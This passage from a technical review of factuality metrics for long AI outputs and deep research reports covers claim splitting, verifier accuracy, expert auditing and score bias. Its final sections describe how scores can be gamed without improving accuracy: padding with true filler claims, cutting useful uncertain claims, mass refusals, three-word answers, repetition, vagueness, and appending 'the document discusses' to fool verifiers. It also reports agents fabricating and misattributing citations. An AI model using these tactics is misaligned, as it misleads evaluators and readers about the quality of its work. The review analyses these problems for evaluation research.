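Rankings are less reliable, because changing the splitter can reverse them. GPT-4 beats ChatGPT by 2.6 to 4.0 points with the six prompted methods but loses by 1.2 with PredPatt. Models with closer scores can switch order even among the prompted methods. Alpaca 65B beats InstructGPT by 3.9 points with the Russell-inspired examples but trails it by 0.4 with the WiCE prompt. These models are obsolete, but a gap of two or three points between current systems could just as easily come from the splitter as from the systems themselves.

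To choose between splitters, Wanner and colleagues propose DecompScore, the average number of claims per text that follow from the original sentences. The Russell-inspired method scores 42.3, FActScore's prompt 31.7 and the WiCE prompt 20.0. DecompScore gives no credit for invented claims, but otherwise it rewards having more claims, so a splitter could raise its score by adding ones like "California exists". The team also didn't compare the FActScores with human ones. A high DecompScore is therefore weak evidence that 33.0% is a more accurate average for these biographies than 35.3%.

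### What small claims lose

The case for small claims is that they show where an error is. A verifier that receives a large claim may overlook the false part. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh evidence against the third, so the verifier accepts the whole claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same pattern among its errors.

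But a small claim can lose the condition that made it true. The electric buses run 150 kilometres on one charge in January and 250 in June. Suppose the report correctly gives the January range, but the splitter leaves out the month and writes "The buses run 150 kilometres on one charge." The verifier finds the manufacturer's figure of 250 and rejects the claim. If the report wrongly says that the buses run 250 kilometres in January, leaving out the month makes the claim match the manufacturer's figure, and the verifier accepts it.

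Names cause similar trouble. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that says she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with her name is not enough, because a page about a different Ann Jansson could support the claim. Adding too much detail is also a problem. If the claim calls her the footballer born on 6 May 1957 who played for Hammarby IF, a page that omits her birthday no longer fully supports it.

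Gunjal and Durrett call a claim a *molecular fact* if it is unambiguous on its own and, among the unambiguous versions, is the one that the most documents would fully support. For example, "rugby player" is a better way to identify Jason Martin than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more pages about him are likely to mention it.

Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with somebody else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on a page about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for bare atomic claims, 73.4% with SAFE's rewriting step, 74.7% for molecular facts, and 76.2% for a simple prompt that added context more freely. Context helped, but molecular facts, which are designed to add the right amount, came second. Gunjal and Durrett judged that 52% of them had enough context to be unambiguous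 and no more, against 16% for the simple prompt, though they looked at only 25 claims. None of the methods got more than 39% of the unsupported claims right, so shared names remain a serious problem even after rewriting.

In another test, they generated evidence that left out one detail, to see how often rewriting adds an unnecessary detail that makes a claim fail. This happened to 1.7% of claims with SAFE's rewriting and 9.6% with the simple prompt. At the higher rate, a biography with 35 facts would contain about three such claims. Real evidence has different gaps, so the number of wrong verdicts in practice could be quite different.

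### Claimify

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that people can't reliably judge whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. In one of their examples, John Smith defends government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" sounds complete, but a search might show that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and the verifier would then reject the claim. By contrast, a claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency looks incomplete, but "the court" can only mean the US Supreme Court.

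They therefore test whether adding context to a claim changes its verdict. A language model writes a second version of each claim with as much context as possible. The evaluator searches for evidence for each version separately and compares the two verdicts.

Their own splitter, Claimify, works in three stages:

1. It removes sentences, or parts of sentences, that nobody could verify.
2. It looks for ambiguity and tries to resolve it from the question and the surrounding text. If readers would probably disagree about the meaning, it discards the whole sentence.
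3. It splits what remains into claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other splitters on 396 answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. About 99% of Claimify's and VeriScore's claims followed from the text, as did 97% of SAFE's. Claimify captured 88% of the verifiable details and VeriScore only 56%. SAFE captured 87%, but it also explicitly included about three quarters of the unverifiable details, compared with 11% for Claimify. Claimify therefore improves the choice of what to check, at least on this one set of answers and with GPT-4o doing both the splitting and most of the judging.

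The improvement in context was much smaller. With Google as the source of evidence, fuller context reversed the verdict on 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 11.9% to 13.0% of those from the three other splitters.

Most of these reversals cancel out in the average, as a verifier's mistakes can. For Claimify, 6.5% of claims passed in the short version and failed in the full one, while 5.0% did the opposite, a net change of 1.5 points. The reversals still matter to an editor who wants to know which sentences to correct, though they may not matter to someone comparing two systems.

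### When splitting makes verdicts worse

Some verifiers do better without splitting. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) gave verifiers either a whole text or the claims from one of three splitters, then combined the results into one verdict on the text. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores about 50%.

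On 382 short passages from Wikipedia, a fairly strong verifier called MiniCheck scored 80.0% without splitting. Its score fell to 71.1% with FActScore's splitter and to 76.8% even with the best splitter. A weaker verifier, AlignScore, rose from 54.8% to 56.9% with FActScore's splitter, which is still close to guessing.

Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be a verifier's accuracy on text of complexity *k*. The original text has complexity *k*ₒ and the claims have a lower average complexity *k*d. Searching for evidence once introduces errors at rate *e*, while splitting and then searching for every claim introduces errors at a higher rate *E*. Splitting helps if

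*A*(*k*d) × (1 − *E*) > *A*(*k*ₒ) × (1 − *e*)

Suppose *e* is 5% and *E* is 15%. If a weak verifier is 60% accurate on whole texts and 80% accurate on small claims, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 68%. If a strong verifier is 90% accurate on whole texts and 93% accurate on small claims, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from about 86% to 79%. Hu and colleagues did not measure *E*, so the formula plausibly explains their results but can't be used to predict new ones.

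They did find the implied pattern when they varied the length of the text and the number of claims. For single-sentence texts, F1, here a measure of how well the verifier identifies supported texts, fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For six-sentence texts, it rose from 0.68 to 0.79 with two claims, then fell back to 0.68 with nine. Longer texts benefit from some splitting, but FActScore splits far more than that.

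This evidence doesn't transfer directly to FActScore. Hu and colleagues needed one verdict per text, and their way of combining verdicts could fail an otherwise fine text because of a few wrong rejections. In FActScore, a wrong rejection lowers the score by only one claim's share. The kinds of mistakes that splitters make do transfer. FActScore's splitter tended to break simple facts into too many pieces, VeriScore's tended to leave things out, and both could lose the links between facts. In the oddest mistake, the splitter turned a false statement that Ferdinand Marcos and Jose Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund into claims that they did *not* found them. A verifier would accept those claims, so the false statement would raise the text's score. The prompt in *MedSNIP* (2026), a project on medical fact-checking, explicitly tells the splitter not to correct claims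 that look wrong.

Other studies also give mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the verifier, found that splitting claims made almost no difference to GPT-4's results, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions led the model to side issues. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a partial explanation. On one dataset, splitting raised F1 by about 6 points when each small claim came with its own matching evidence, but made almost no difference when all the small claims shared the evidence for the whole claim. So even good splitting may not help if the search step can't find evidence for each small claim.

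### TriQua: keeping the condition but counting it separately

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, try to get the benefits of both sizes. Their method writes a simple fact as a base statement with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "France – is located in – Europe". A more complicated fact also gets *qualifiers*, which give a time, place, cause or other condition. Their example is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", which becomes:

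- Base statement: France – has population of – 64.5 million
- Qualifier: the time is 2026
- Qualifier: the figure excludes overseas departments

The verifier checks all three parts together, so it is clear which population the number refers to. It marks any part that is wrong. The score is the number of supported parts divided by the total, counting repeated parts once. If only the year were wrong, this sentence would score 2/3. VeriScore, which keeps the sentence as a single claim, would give it 0.

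Partial credit is not always deserved, though. If the bus report claims a range of 250 kilometres in January, TriQua could mark only the month as wrong and give the sentence half marks. The base statement, that the bus has a range of 250 kilometres, is true in June, but the report claimed it for January.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the claims followed from the text (*entailment*) and whether they made sense on their own (*decontextualisation*). They compared TriQua with VeriScore and with RefChecker, which uses base statements without qualifiers. Two language models, Qwen and GLM, judged the claims. Each cell gives the percentage of claims that passed, first according to Qwen and then according to GLM.

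| Test | RefChecker | VeriScore | TriQua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, entailment | 99.5 / 99.2 | 99.6 / 99.1 | 99.6 / 99.1 |
| Biographies, decontextualisation | 98.4 / 97.7 | 99.2 / 98.5 | 97.8 / 97.3 |
| LongFact, entailment | 92.9 / 90.6 | 97.0 / 95.7 | 98.5 / 98.1 |
| LongFact, decontextualisation | 91.3 / 92.4 | 98.0 / 96.8 | 95.4 / 94.2 |

All three methods do well on biographies, though TriQua is slightly worse than the others at making claims stand alone. The methods differ more on the LongFact answers, which cover more abstract subjects. TriQua is the most faithful to the text on these answers, but VeriScore is still better at supplying context. Liu and colleagues read some of VeriScore's claims and found that it sometimes added context that was not in the text, which would explain its lower entailment. Qwen was partly judging its own work because it also did the splitting,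 but GLM ranked the three methods in the same order on LongFact.

TriQua's scores were also slightly closer to human ones. On 157 biographies with Qwen as the model, its average gap was 8.2 points, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. The human scores came from FActScore's atomic facts, which favours any method that counts small units.

On short claims that came with their evidence, Qwen did best without splitting, with an F1 of 86.2 out of 100, compared with 85.9 using TriQua and 83.6 using VeriScore. With a smaller Qwen model, TriQua scored about 4 points lower than no splitting. Splitting did worse partly because a claim failed if any of its parts did. These results don't support the idea that splitting makes a modern verifier more accurate, though the test doesn't cover long reports, where smaller claims might make it easier to find evidence. The stronger reason to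 split is that calculating the share of supported claims requires dividing the text into claims that can be counted.

### No agreed size

Researchers have not settled how large a claim should be, or even agreed on the goal of splitting. Wanner and colleagues reward small claims, while Metropolitansky and Larson ignore size. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that any fixed rule will struggle with texts that differ in how densely they present facts, and proposes a splitter that adapts.

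Careful splitting with one method can still work well. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of how 120 text segments were split. The check found problems in 11 of them, mostly minor. Correcting the splits changed the scores of those 11 segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120. This suggests that a good splitter's occasional mistakes have little effect on scores, but it doesn't show how a different claim size would affect them.

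*MedSNIP* sets the size of a claim by convention instead. In health answers for consumers, "X can cause drowsiness, dizziness, and confusion" counts as three claims, one per side effect. In clinical case descriptions, the default is one claim per sentence. If the drug does not cause confusion, the sentence scores 67% under the consumer rule and 0% under the clinical one. Each rule may suit its own kind of text, but a consumer answer and a clinical description with the same score are not necessarily equally accurate.

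## How far can the verdict on each fact be trusted?

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, discuss the claim that ADHD drugs do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Suppose a report makes this claim but links by mistake to a page about dosage. The verdict then depends on what the verifier has to decide:

- *Does the cited page support the claim?* No, because the page is about dosage.
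- *Does a chosen source support it?* Yes, if the source is the 2011 study by Habel and colleagues, which found no increase in serious acute events.
- *Is it right, given all the evidence?* This is less clear. Newer research with longer follow-up, such as a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, reports a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, which is a broader category.

FActScore checks each fact against one chosen source, while SAFE and VeriScore search the web, which is closer to considering all the evidence. Evaluators of deep research reports often check only the cited pages, since the report supplies the links.

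### What a citation check covers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, compute two scores from the same verdicts:

citation faithfulness = supported claims / claims with a citation

groundedness = supported claims / all claims

On one set of 101 research questions, an OpenAI deep research system scored 63.6% for faithfulness and 28.8% for groundedness. The choice of score also changes the ranking. An open-source agent from LangChain was slightly ahead of Perplexity's on faithfulness (72.5% to 71.7%) but far behind on groundedness (39.7% to 56.4%). Neither score measures how many of the uncited claims are true, because the verifier looks for evidence only on cited pages.

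When Chen and colleagues asked Perplexity's agent to reflect on its report and revise it, 68% of the revised reports had no citations at all. Faithfulness fell by 56 to 67 points, depending on the question set. The revised reports might still have been mostly correct, but without citations, readers could not check them against their sources.

A cited page can also be wrong. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a report says that some researchers train special models to evaluate long texts, and cites a paper that attributes this to an earlier work. The verifier accepted the claim, but the cited paper had misdescribed the earlier work, which only used existing language models as judges.

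*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) therefore has a model judge search the web to decide whether a page's central claim is real. The judge's instructions state that fabricated pages often have plausible addresses, and that not having heard of something is no reason to reject it. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of check. Its verifier checks only claims that could affect the judgment of the report, starting with the cited pages and searching further if needed. This saves money but leaves most claims unchecked.

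### Wrong, or just unknown?

VeriScore labels both disproved and unsettled claims "unsupported". *MiroEval* (2026), a test of deep research systems by the MiroMind team, labels claims as right, wrong, conflict or unknown. The table gives MiroEval's counts for four systems on 70 questions, with two scores calculated from them.

| System | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Right, as % of all | Right, as % of right and wrong |
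|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3,335 | 170 | 496 | 83.4 | 95.1 |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 3,746 | 161 | 673 | 81.8 | 95.9 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 1,706 | 244 | 380 | 73.2 | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,838 | 338 | 910 | 69.5 | 89.4 |

OpenAI's system scores higher than MiroThinker, MiroMind's own system, if claims marked unknown count as failures, but lower if they are left out. Qwen and Claude also swap places. Leaving out the unknowns is not obviously fairer, since a system could then fill its reports with claims that nobody can check without lowering its score. Publishing all the counts is safest, because readers can then calculate either score.

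*MiroEval* labels a claim "conflict" when the sources disagree, for example when a spreadsheet contradicts a website. The verifier doesn't determine which source is correct. *MiroEval* reports this label only for tasks where the user attached files, and about 3% of the claims in those tasks received it.

Huang and colleagues give each whole sentence one of three labels. A sentence is *supported* if at least one source backs every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. It is *contradictory* if a reliable source refutes any part and no equally strong source supports that part. Otherwise it is *inconclusive*, which covers both missing evidence and unresolved disagreement. For example, one report called reinforcement learning the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under uncertainty. A specialist marked this inconclusive because recent reviews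 describe the approach as promising, but few studies compare it directly with the alternatives.

### How well do specialists check claims?

Huang and colleagues also tested whether people with the right expertise can give reliable verdicts on deep research reports. They recruited PhD students who had published in the fields they would check, which included control theory, education and public health. Each student wrote six research questions, received reports on them from three AI systems, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test set has 15 reports, so about five students seem to have contributed to it.

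The students judged about 40 claims per report. Among these claims, the team had hidden 143 with known answers. Of the 143, 23 were true statements with a narrow scope and a citation that clearly supported them. The other 120 were real sentences from the reports into which the team had inserted an error. Labeling an altered sentence is much easier than checking a sentence from scratch, because the team only had to confirm that the change had made it wrong.

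The inserted errors followed a taxonomy based on mistakes the team had seen in real reports, grouped by the stage of research at which they occur:

- *Collection errors* happen while gathering evidence. For example, the team swapped the names of two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil, so that each got credit for the other's finding. Invented sources, outdated sources and omitted counter-evidence also belong here.
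- *Analysis errors* happen while interpreting evidence. One report estimated that about one bacterial cell in 1,000 carries a resistance gene, and the team changed this to one in 300. Other examples are mistaking correlation for causation and merging the results of separate studies.
- *Generalisation errors* stretch a finding too far. A study of language learners found that perseverance was among the factors associated with better listening scores, and the team turned it into the primary factor.

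A check of the cited page can catch the changed number, but it can't catch omitted counter-evidence, because that is by definition somewhere else.

Working alone, the students judged 87 of the 143 planted claims correctly, or 60.8%. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, since 120 of them were false. The students must have missed between 33 and 56 of those 120 errors. But many of the errors were deliberately subtle, so the students might do better on the mistakes that systems make on their own.

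Those mistakes were common too. Of the test claims the team had not altered, 27% were unsupported. The team deliberately chose claims that were important or that an automatic checker had flagged, so this figure is not an error rate for whole reports.

### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues concluded that a benchmark shouldn't treat one round of expert labels as final. In their procedure, *audit-then-score*, a model can challenge the labels before being scored against them:

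1. The model, or *challenger*, gives its own verdict on every claim.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor compares this with the reasons for the current label, and changes the label only if the challenger's case is stronger.
4. The team updates the benchmark and then scores the challenger against the new version.

After their initial round, the students served as auditors for three rounds, each with a stronger challenger. Their accuracy on the planted claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

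In the first of these audits, the challenger on its own was right about 104 claims and the students on their own about 87, but together they got 115 right. The students corrected 32 of their wrong verdicts by accepting the challenger's, and kept 19 right verdicts when the challenger was wrong. They changed a right verdict to a wrong one on only 4 claims. Both were wrong on another 16, and the audit corrected none of them. An audit depends on disagreement to find mistakes, so a mistake that people and models share can survive every round.

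The study had no group of students who rechecked their answers without a challenger's help, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. Still, the three audit rounds took only about a third of the experts' total time.

### A verifier that reads whole documents

The team also built its own verifier, DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report for context, plans several different searches, and summarises the documents it finds. It then uses follow-up questions to look in each document for details the summary may have left out, and searches again if the evidence is still insufficient. The team compared it with other verifiers on the audited benchmark, using GPT-4.1 as the underlying model for all of them and counting "inconclusive" as unsupported.

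| Verifier | Verdicts that were correct (%) | Supported claims that it accepted (%) | Accepted claims that were supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5 | 37.0 | 71.9 |
| SAFE | 55.9 | 40.6 | 76.3 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1 | 98.9 | 66.7 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4 | 88.2 | 85.7 |

DeepFact-Eval beat SAFE by 27.5 points and GPT-Researcher, a research agent that the team repurposed as a verifier, by 14.3. SAFE rejected most supported claims, because the evidence for a technical statement is often spread across a document and doesn't show up in a search extract. GPT-Researcher accepted almost every claim, often because it had found documents on the same topic.

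The gap to SAFE is probably somewhat inflated, because SAFE judges small claims and the team failed a whole sentence if SAFE rejected any part of it. If SAFE correctly accepted each supported claim 80% of the time, independently of the others, a true sentence containing four such claims would pass only 41% of the time.

A more serious problem is that two versions of DeepFact-Eval were challengers in the audits. Their arguments helped set the labels that DeepFact-Eval then had to match. The result still has some value, because people approved each change and another challenger, SmolAgents, scored only 68.8%. But results on other datasets are better evidence.

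On 188 claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with paper abstracts, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the existing labels 84.6% of the time. The team examined the 29 disagreements and found that in 12 the abstract didn't justify the label. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labeled as supported. The abstract reported no convincing link for *common* variants of the gene, but other research shows that some rare variants raise the risk.

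Huang and colleagues estimate that DeepFact-Eval's true accuracy on SciFact is 94.7%, which is probably too high. Specialists could settle only 10 of the other 17 disagreements, and they sided with the original label in 6 of those. The team also rechecked only the disagreements, which can raise the verifier's score but never lower it.

More accurate verdicts are expensive. DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim, or about $128 for a report with 110 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten reduces the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy falls to 76.3%.

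### Could the benchmark drift towards the models?

If models keep proposing changes to the labels, the benchmark may gradually adopt their habits, such as which sources they find and what kind of argument they prefer. Later models with the same habits would then score well for agreeing with their predecessors. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which will grow because they plan to let models do most of the auditing. They propose several safeguards:

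- A challenger can trigger an audit only if it beats the current benchmark on the planted claims.
- The maintainers keep monitoring accuracy on these claims for signs of decline.
- Experts re-audit the benchmark once updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts.
- Every version has a record of changes, and published scores must name the version used.

The planted claims guard well against careless auditing but less well against drift, because their answers are known and mostly narrow, while drift is more likely on questions where the literature disagrees. A benchmark could keep a perfect score on swapped citations and still lean towards one side of a medical controversy. The expert re-audit addresses drift more directly, but only if the experts look for evidence themselves and don't just read the models' arguments.

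The team also tried changing labels only when a human and a model auditor agreed. Accuracy on the planted claims rose from 86% to 88% in the second audit round but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, so the stricter rule blocked some good corrections as well as bad ones.

### Checking the whole research record

All of these verdicts concern the finished report, but some researchers also check the record of how a system produced it, including its plans, searches and notes on what it read. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, split this record into small claims and actions. Their verifier first compares each claim in the report with the pages cited for it. If these don't support the claim, it searches everything else the system retrieved. A claim supported only there counts as *misattribution*, because the system cited the wrong source, and a claim with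 no support in any of the material counts as *fabrication*.

Systems with similar total error rates can have a different mix of errors. About 22% of claims from each of OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity were either fabricated or misattributed. But OpenAI had 14.6% fabrication and 7.5% misattribution, whereas Perplexity had 9.8% and 12.2%. Misattribution can be fixed by changing the link, while a fabricated claim needs new evidence or has to be removed. These rates come from 100 questions chosen because they tended to cause errors, so rates on ordinary questions are probably lower. Some of the claims counted as fabricated may also be true facts that the model learned in training.

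The verifier also checks actions, which fail if they depart from what the user asked for or build on an earlier unsupported claim. Suppose the system behind the bus report wrongly noted that every depot already had fast chargers, then searched only for buses that need them. The search would be misdirected even if every later claim about those buses were correct. Zhan and colleagues found this kind of *propagation* in fewer than 2% of actions. Where errors did lead to others, more than 57% of the original errors for Gemini and OpenAI came from the first third of the record.

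The record also shows which retrieved information a system didn't use. All six systems were more likely to leave out relevant information when it appeared in only a few of the retrieved passages. For example, a system could easily leave out one city's winter measurements if they appeared in a single passage and twenty others were copies of the manufacturer's brochure.

Zhan and colleagues' verifier was 95.2% accurate on general claims checked against Wikipedia and 87.3% accurate on scientific ones. It is instructed to choose "supported" when in doubt, so it probably misses some errors. Two people also reviewed about 8,800 of its units of analysis. They found problems with 71% in the first round, 46% in the second and 4% in the third, and the instructions were changed between rounds. The 4% is probably too low, because the reviewers seem to have used the same 20 records in every round.

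*MiroEval* compares the record with the report in both directions. Its model judge gave the best system 87.0 out of 100 for carrying its findings into the report, but only 63.3 for conclusions that could be traced back to the research. A conclusion that can't be traced may be invented, or it may be a sound inference that the system never recorded. Companies also decide how much of the record to reveal. For instance, Zhan and colleagues could not see Grok's planning steps.

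### What wrong verdicts do to an average

It is tempting to think that a few wrong verdicts don't matter in a score based on hundreds of claims. That is true only of the random part of the error. Let *t* be the true share of supported claims, *a* the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts, and *b* the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

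expected score = *at* + *b*(1 − *t*)

Suppose a verifier gets 10% of supported claims and 10% of unsupported claims wrong, so *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1. If 95% of a report's claims are supported, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. The score is too low because the report has far more supported claims to reject by mistake than unsupported claims to accept by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, chance typically moves the score by about 3 points around 86% with 100 claims, and by about 1.5 points with 400. Checking more claims therefore makes the score more stable, but its expected value stays 9 points too low.

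Verdict errors within a report are rarely independent, because many of its claims rely on the same sources. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, then *n* claims give only as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. When *r* is just 0.05, 400 claims are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and chance moves the score by about 7 points. Huang and colleagues allow for this by treating each report, not each claim, as one independent observation in their significance tests.

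The bias can be large. The verifiers' results in *DeepFact* imply that about 61% of the test claims were supported, and that SAFE accepted about 33% of all the claims, GPT-Researcher 91% and DeepFact-Eval 63%. Testing more reports of the same kind would not bring the rates for SAFE or GPT-Researcher closer to 61%.

A bias that affects all systems equally still allows a fair ranking. *MiroEval* found that replacing its GPT judge with Gemini raised overall scores by 13 to 17 points but left the order of the systems unchanged, though those scores cover more than factual accuracy. The ranking can be wrong if the verifier makes more mistakes on one system's claims than on another's. Suppose 95% of one system's claims are supported, but by specialist papers that are hard to find, so the verifier accepts only 90% of the supported ones. Another system has 90% of its claims supported by well-known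 websites, and the verifier accepts 98% of those. If the verifier also wrongly accepts 10% of each system's unsupported claims, the more accurate system scores 86% and the other scores 89%.

Researchers can correct for bias if they know the verifier's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates these from a sample of claims that people have labelled, then solves the formula for the true share:

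*t* = (score − *b*)/(*a* − *b*)

For the verifier that gave 86%, this is (0.86 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), which recovers the 95%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, *a* − *b*, is small. In the *DeepFact* test, the denominator is only about 0.21 for both SAFE and GPT-Researcher, so a 2-point error in the measured score becomes almost 10 points after correction. For DeepFact-Eval, the denominator is about 0.65, and the same error becomes about 3 points.

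The correction is also accurate only if the people who label the sample are right. If they miss as many errors as the PhD students did when working alone, they will record some of the verifier's mistakes as correct verdicts, and the corrected score will not account for those mistakes.

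## How can a text raise its score without getting better?

Even if a verifier never made a mistake, a writer could raise a text's factual precision without correcting anything in it. Suppose the evidence supports *S* of a text's *N* claims, and the writer adds a claim that the evidence will support with probability *p*. Expected precision becomes (*S* + *p*)/(*N* + 1), which is higher than *S*/*N* only if

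*p* > *S*/*N*

A new claim raises the expected score if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the text, whether or not it is useful.

A writer can raise a text's precision by adding *filler claims*, which are true and supported but don't help answer the question. Suppose a weak draft of the bus report has 30 claims, 21 of them supported, for a precision of 70%. If the writer adds ten statements that nobody would dispute, such as that buses carry passengers and that January is colder than June, precision rises to 31/40, or 77.5%, although the draft still contains the same nine errors. Adding sixty instead of ten would raise it to 90%.

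The same inequality rewards deletion. A claim with a 60% chance of being supported drags down a draft at 70%, so the writer does better to cut it, even if it concerns the winter range that the council most needs to know. The bar also rises as a text improves. At a precision of 95%, a claim with a 90% chance of being supported lowers the expected score, which makes inferential claims risky to include. (F1@K sets a lower bar, at half the current score, but only until the text has *K* supported claims.)

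*Only Say What You Know* derives a more sensible rule for which statements a model should include. If a correct statement has value *u* to the reader and a wrong one does harm *v*, the model should include a statement when its probability of being correct, *p*, is at least *v*/(*u* + *v*). If an error does three times as much harm as a correct statement does good, the threshold is 75%, regardless of what else is in the text. As a statement's value to the reader falls towards zero, the threshold approaches 100%, so filler is hardly ever worth including.

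### Refusals, short answers, repetition and vagueness

A model can raise its FActScore by declining to answer, and short-answer tests that don't count refusals have the same weakness. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested a published model called KnowRL on 500 short questions. It got 5.71% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 2.00% for the model it was built from. But it refused 93% of the questions, compared with 10% for the base model, and gave two correct answers where the base model gave nine.

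KnowRL's training reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. A model with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, for answering, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is below two thirds. Refusing is arguably good behaviour for a model that gets 2% of its answers right, but the higher accuracy doesn't mean the model knows more.

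Another method in the study, FAITH, trains the model on questions with very short answers. After training, the average length of its biographies fell from 274 words to 3, and they contained an average of 0.4 supported claims. Their precision was still 37.4%, the highest of any method in the comparison and above the untrained model's 35.1%. The problem is clear from F1@K, which fell from about 0.37 for the untrained model to about 0.04 for FAITH.

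Repetition can inflate a score even when nobody is trying to cheat. From one biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, VeriScore twice extracted the claim that she was a community leader, in nearly identical words, and counted both copies as supported. Vagueness can also raise a score, because a claim with less detail has fewer ways to be wrong. "The range of the buses varies with the weather" is less likely to be marked wrong than a claim that the range is 150 kilometres in January, but a council can't use it to plan a route.

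### Core: counting only informative claims

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how far vagueness and repetition can raise a score. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2 from 2019, to write deliberately bad biographies. The uninformative ones state that the person exists, has a name, has done something and is mortal. The repetitive ones rephrase a single easy fact, for instance by stating in twenty different ways that Kalki Koechlin is Indian.

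Their remedy, Core, works between splitting and checking, and can be added to most fact-by-fact metrics:

1. A model estimates the probability *q* of each claim for someone who knows only obvious things about the subject, such as that this is a person who exists. The claim's weight is −log *q*. A claim with a *q* of 0.99 gets a weight of only 0.01, while one with a *q* of 0.05 gets 3.0.
2. Another model finds pairs of claims where one implies the other.
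3. An optimiser picks the set of claims with the highest total weight that contains no such pair. Claims that follow from the obvious ones are left out.
4. The verifier checks only the claims in this set.

The table gives the percentage of claims supported, with and without Core.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0 | 36.2 |
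| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 |

Without Core, GPT-2 scores 82.2% for biographies that contain almost no information, far above Mistral's score for biographies that aren't written to game the metric. Repetition works less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

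Core also helps prevent a text from raising its score by listing alternatives. If a writer doesn't know how a coin landed and says "heads and tails", a splitter produces one true claim and one false one, for a score of 50%. Core can instead keep the combined claim, which is false, so the score is 0%.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, falsified about half of the supported claims, and appended uninformative or repetitive sentences. The falsified versions scored higher than the originals on FActScore after fewer than ten added sentences, but never did so with Core.

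On medical questions, ordinary answers scored 83.4% on SAFE and uninformative text scored 83.6%. This fits the inequality, because adding safe claims barely raises a score that is already about as high as theirs. Core lowered the score of the ordinary medical answers to 71.3%. Nobody labelled by hand which claims were informative, so it is unclear whether those answers contained a lot of padding or Core discarded useful claims.

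The team designed Core to resist the attacks it tested, and warns that others may get through. Core can also count claims that are surprising and unique but useless. For example, its informativeness weight would not exclude a claim about the colour of bus seats, because the colour does not follow from the fact that buses exist. The weight can include a yes-or-no judgment of relevance, but the result then depends on how well a model makes that judgment.

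### Empty phrases

Filler claims are true, so even a perfect verifier accepts them. A writer can also exploit the verifier's mistakes. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for word pairs unusually common in summaries with high factuality scores, and chose the sentence fragment "the document discusses".

They tested the phrase on six metrics that score how well a summary agrees with its source, usually as a number from 0 to 1. On four of them, replacing the whole summary with the phrase raised the average score by more than 0.2. Adding the phrase to the end of a summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors did. In one hand-picked example, the verifier MiniCheck gave 0.005 to the claim that water has a "structural memory", and 0.49 to the same claim followed by the phrase.

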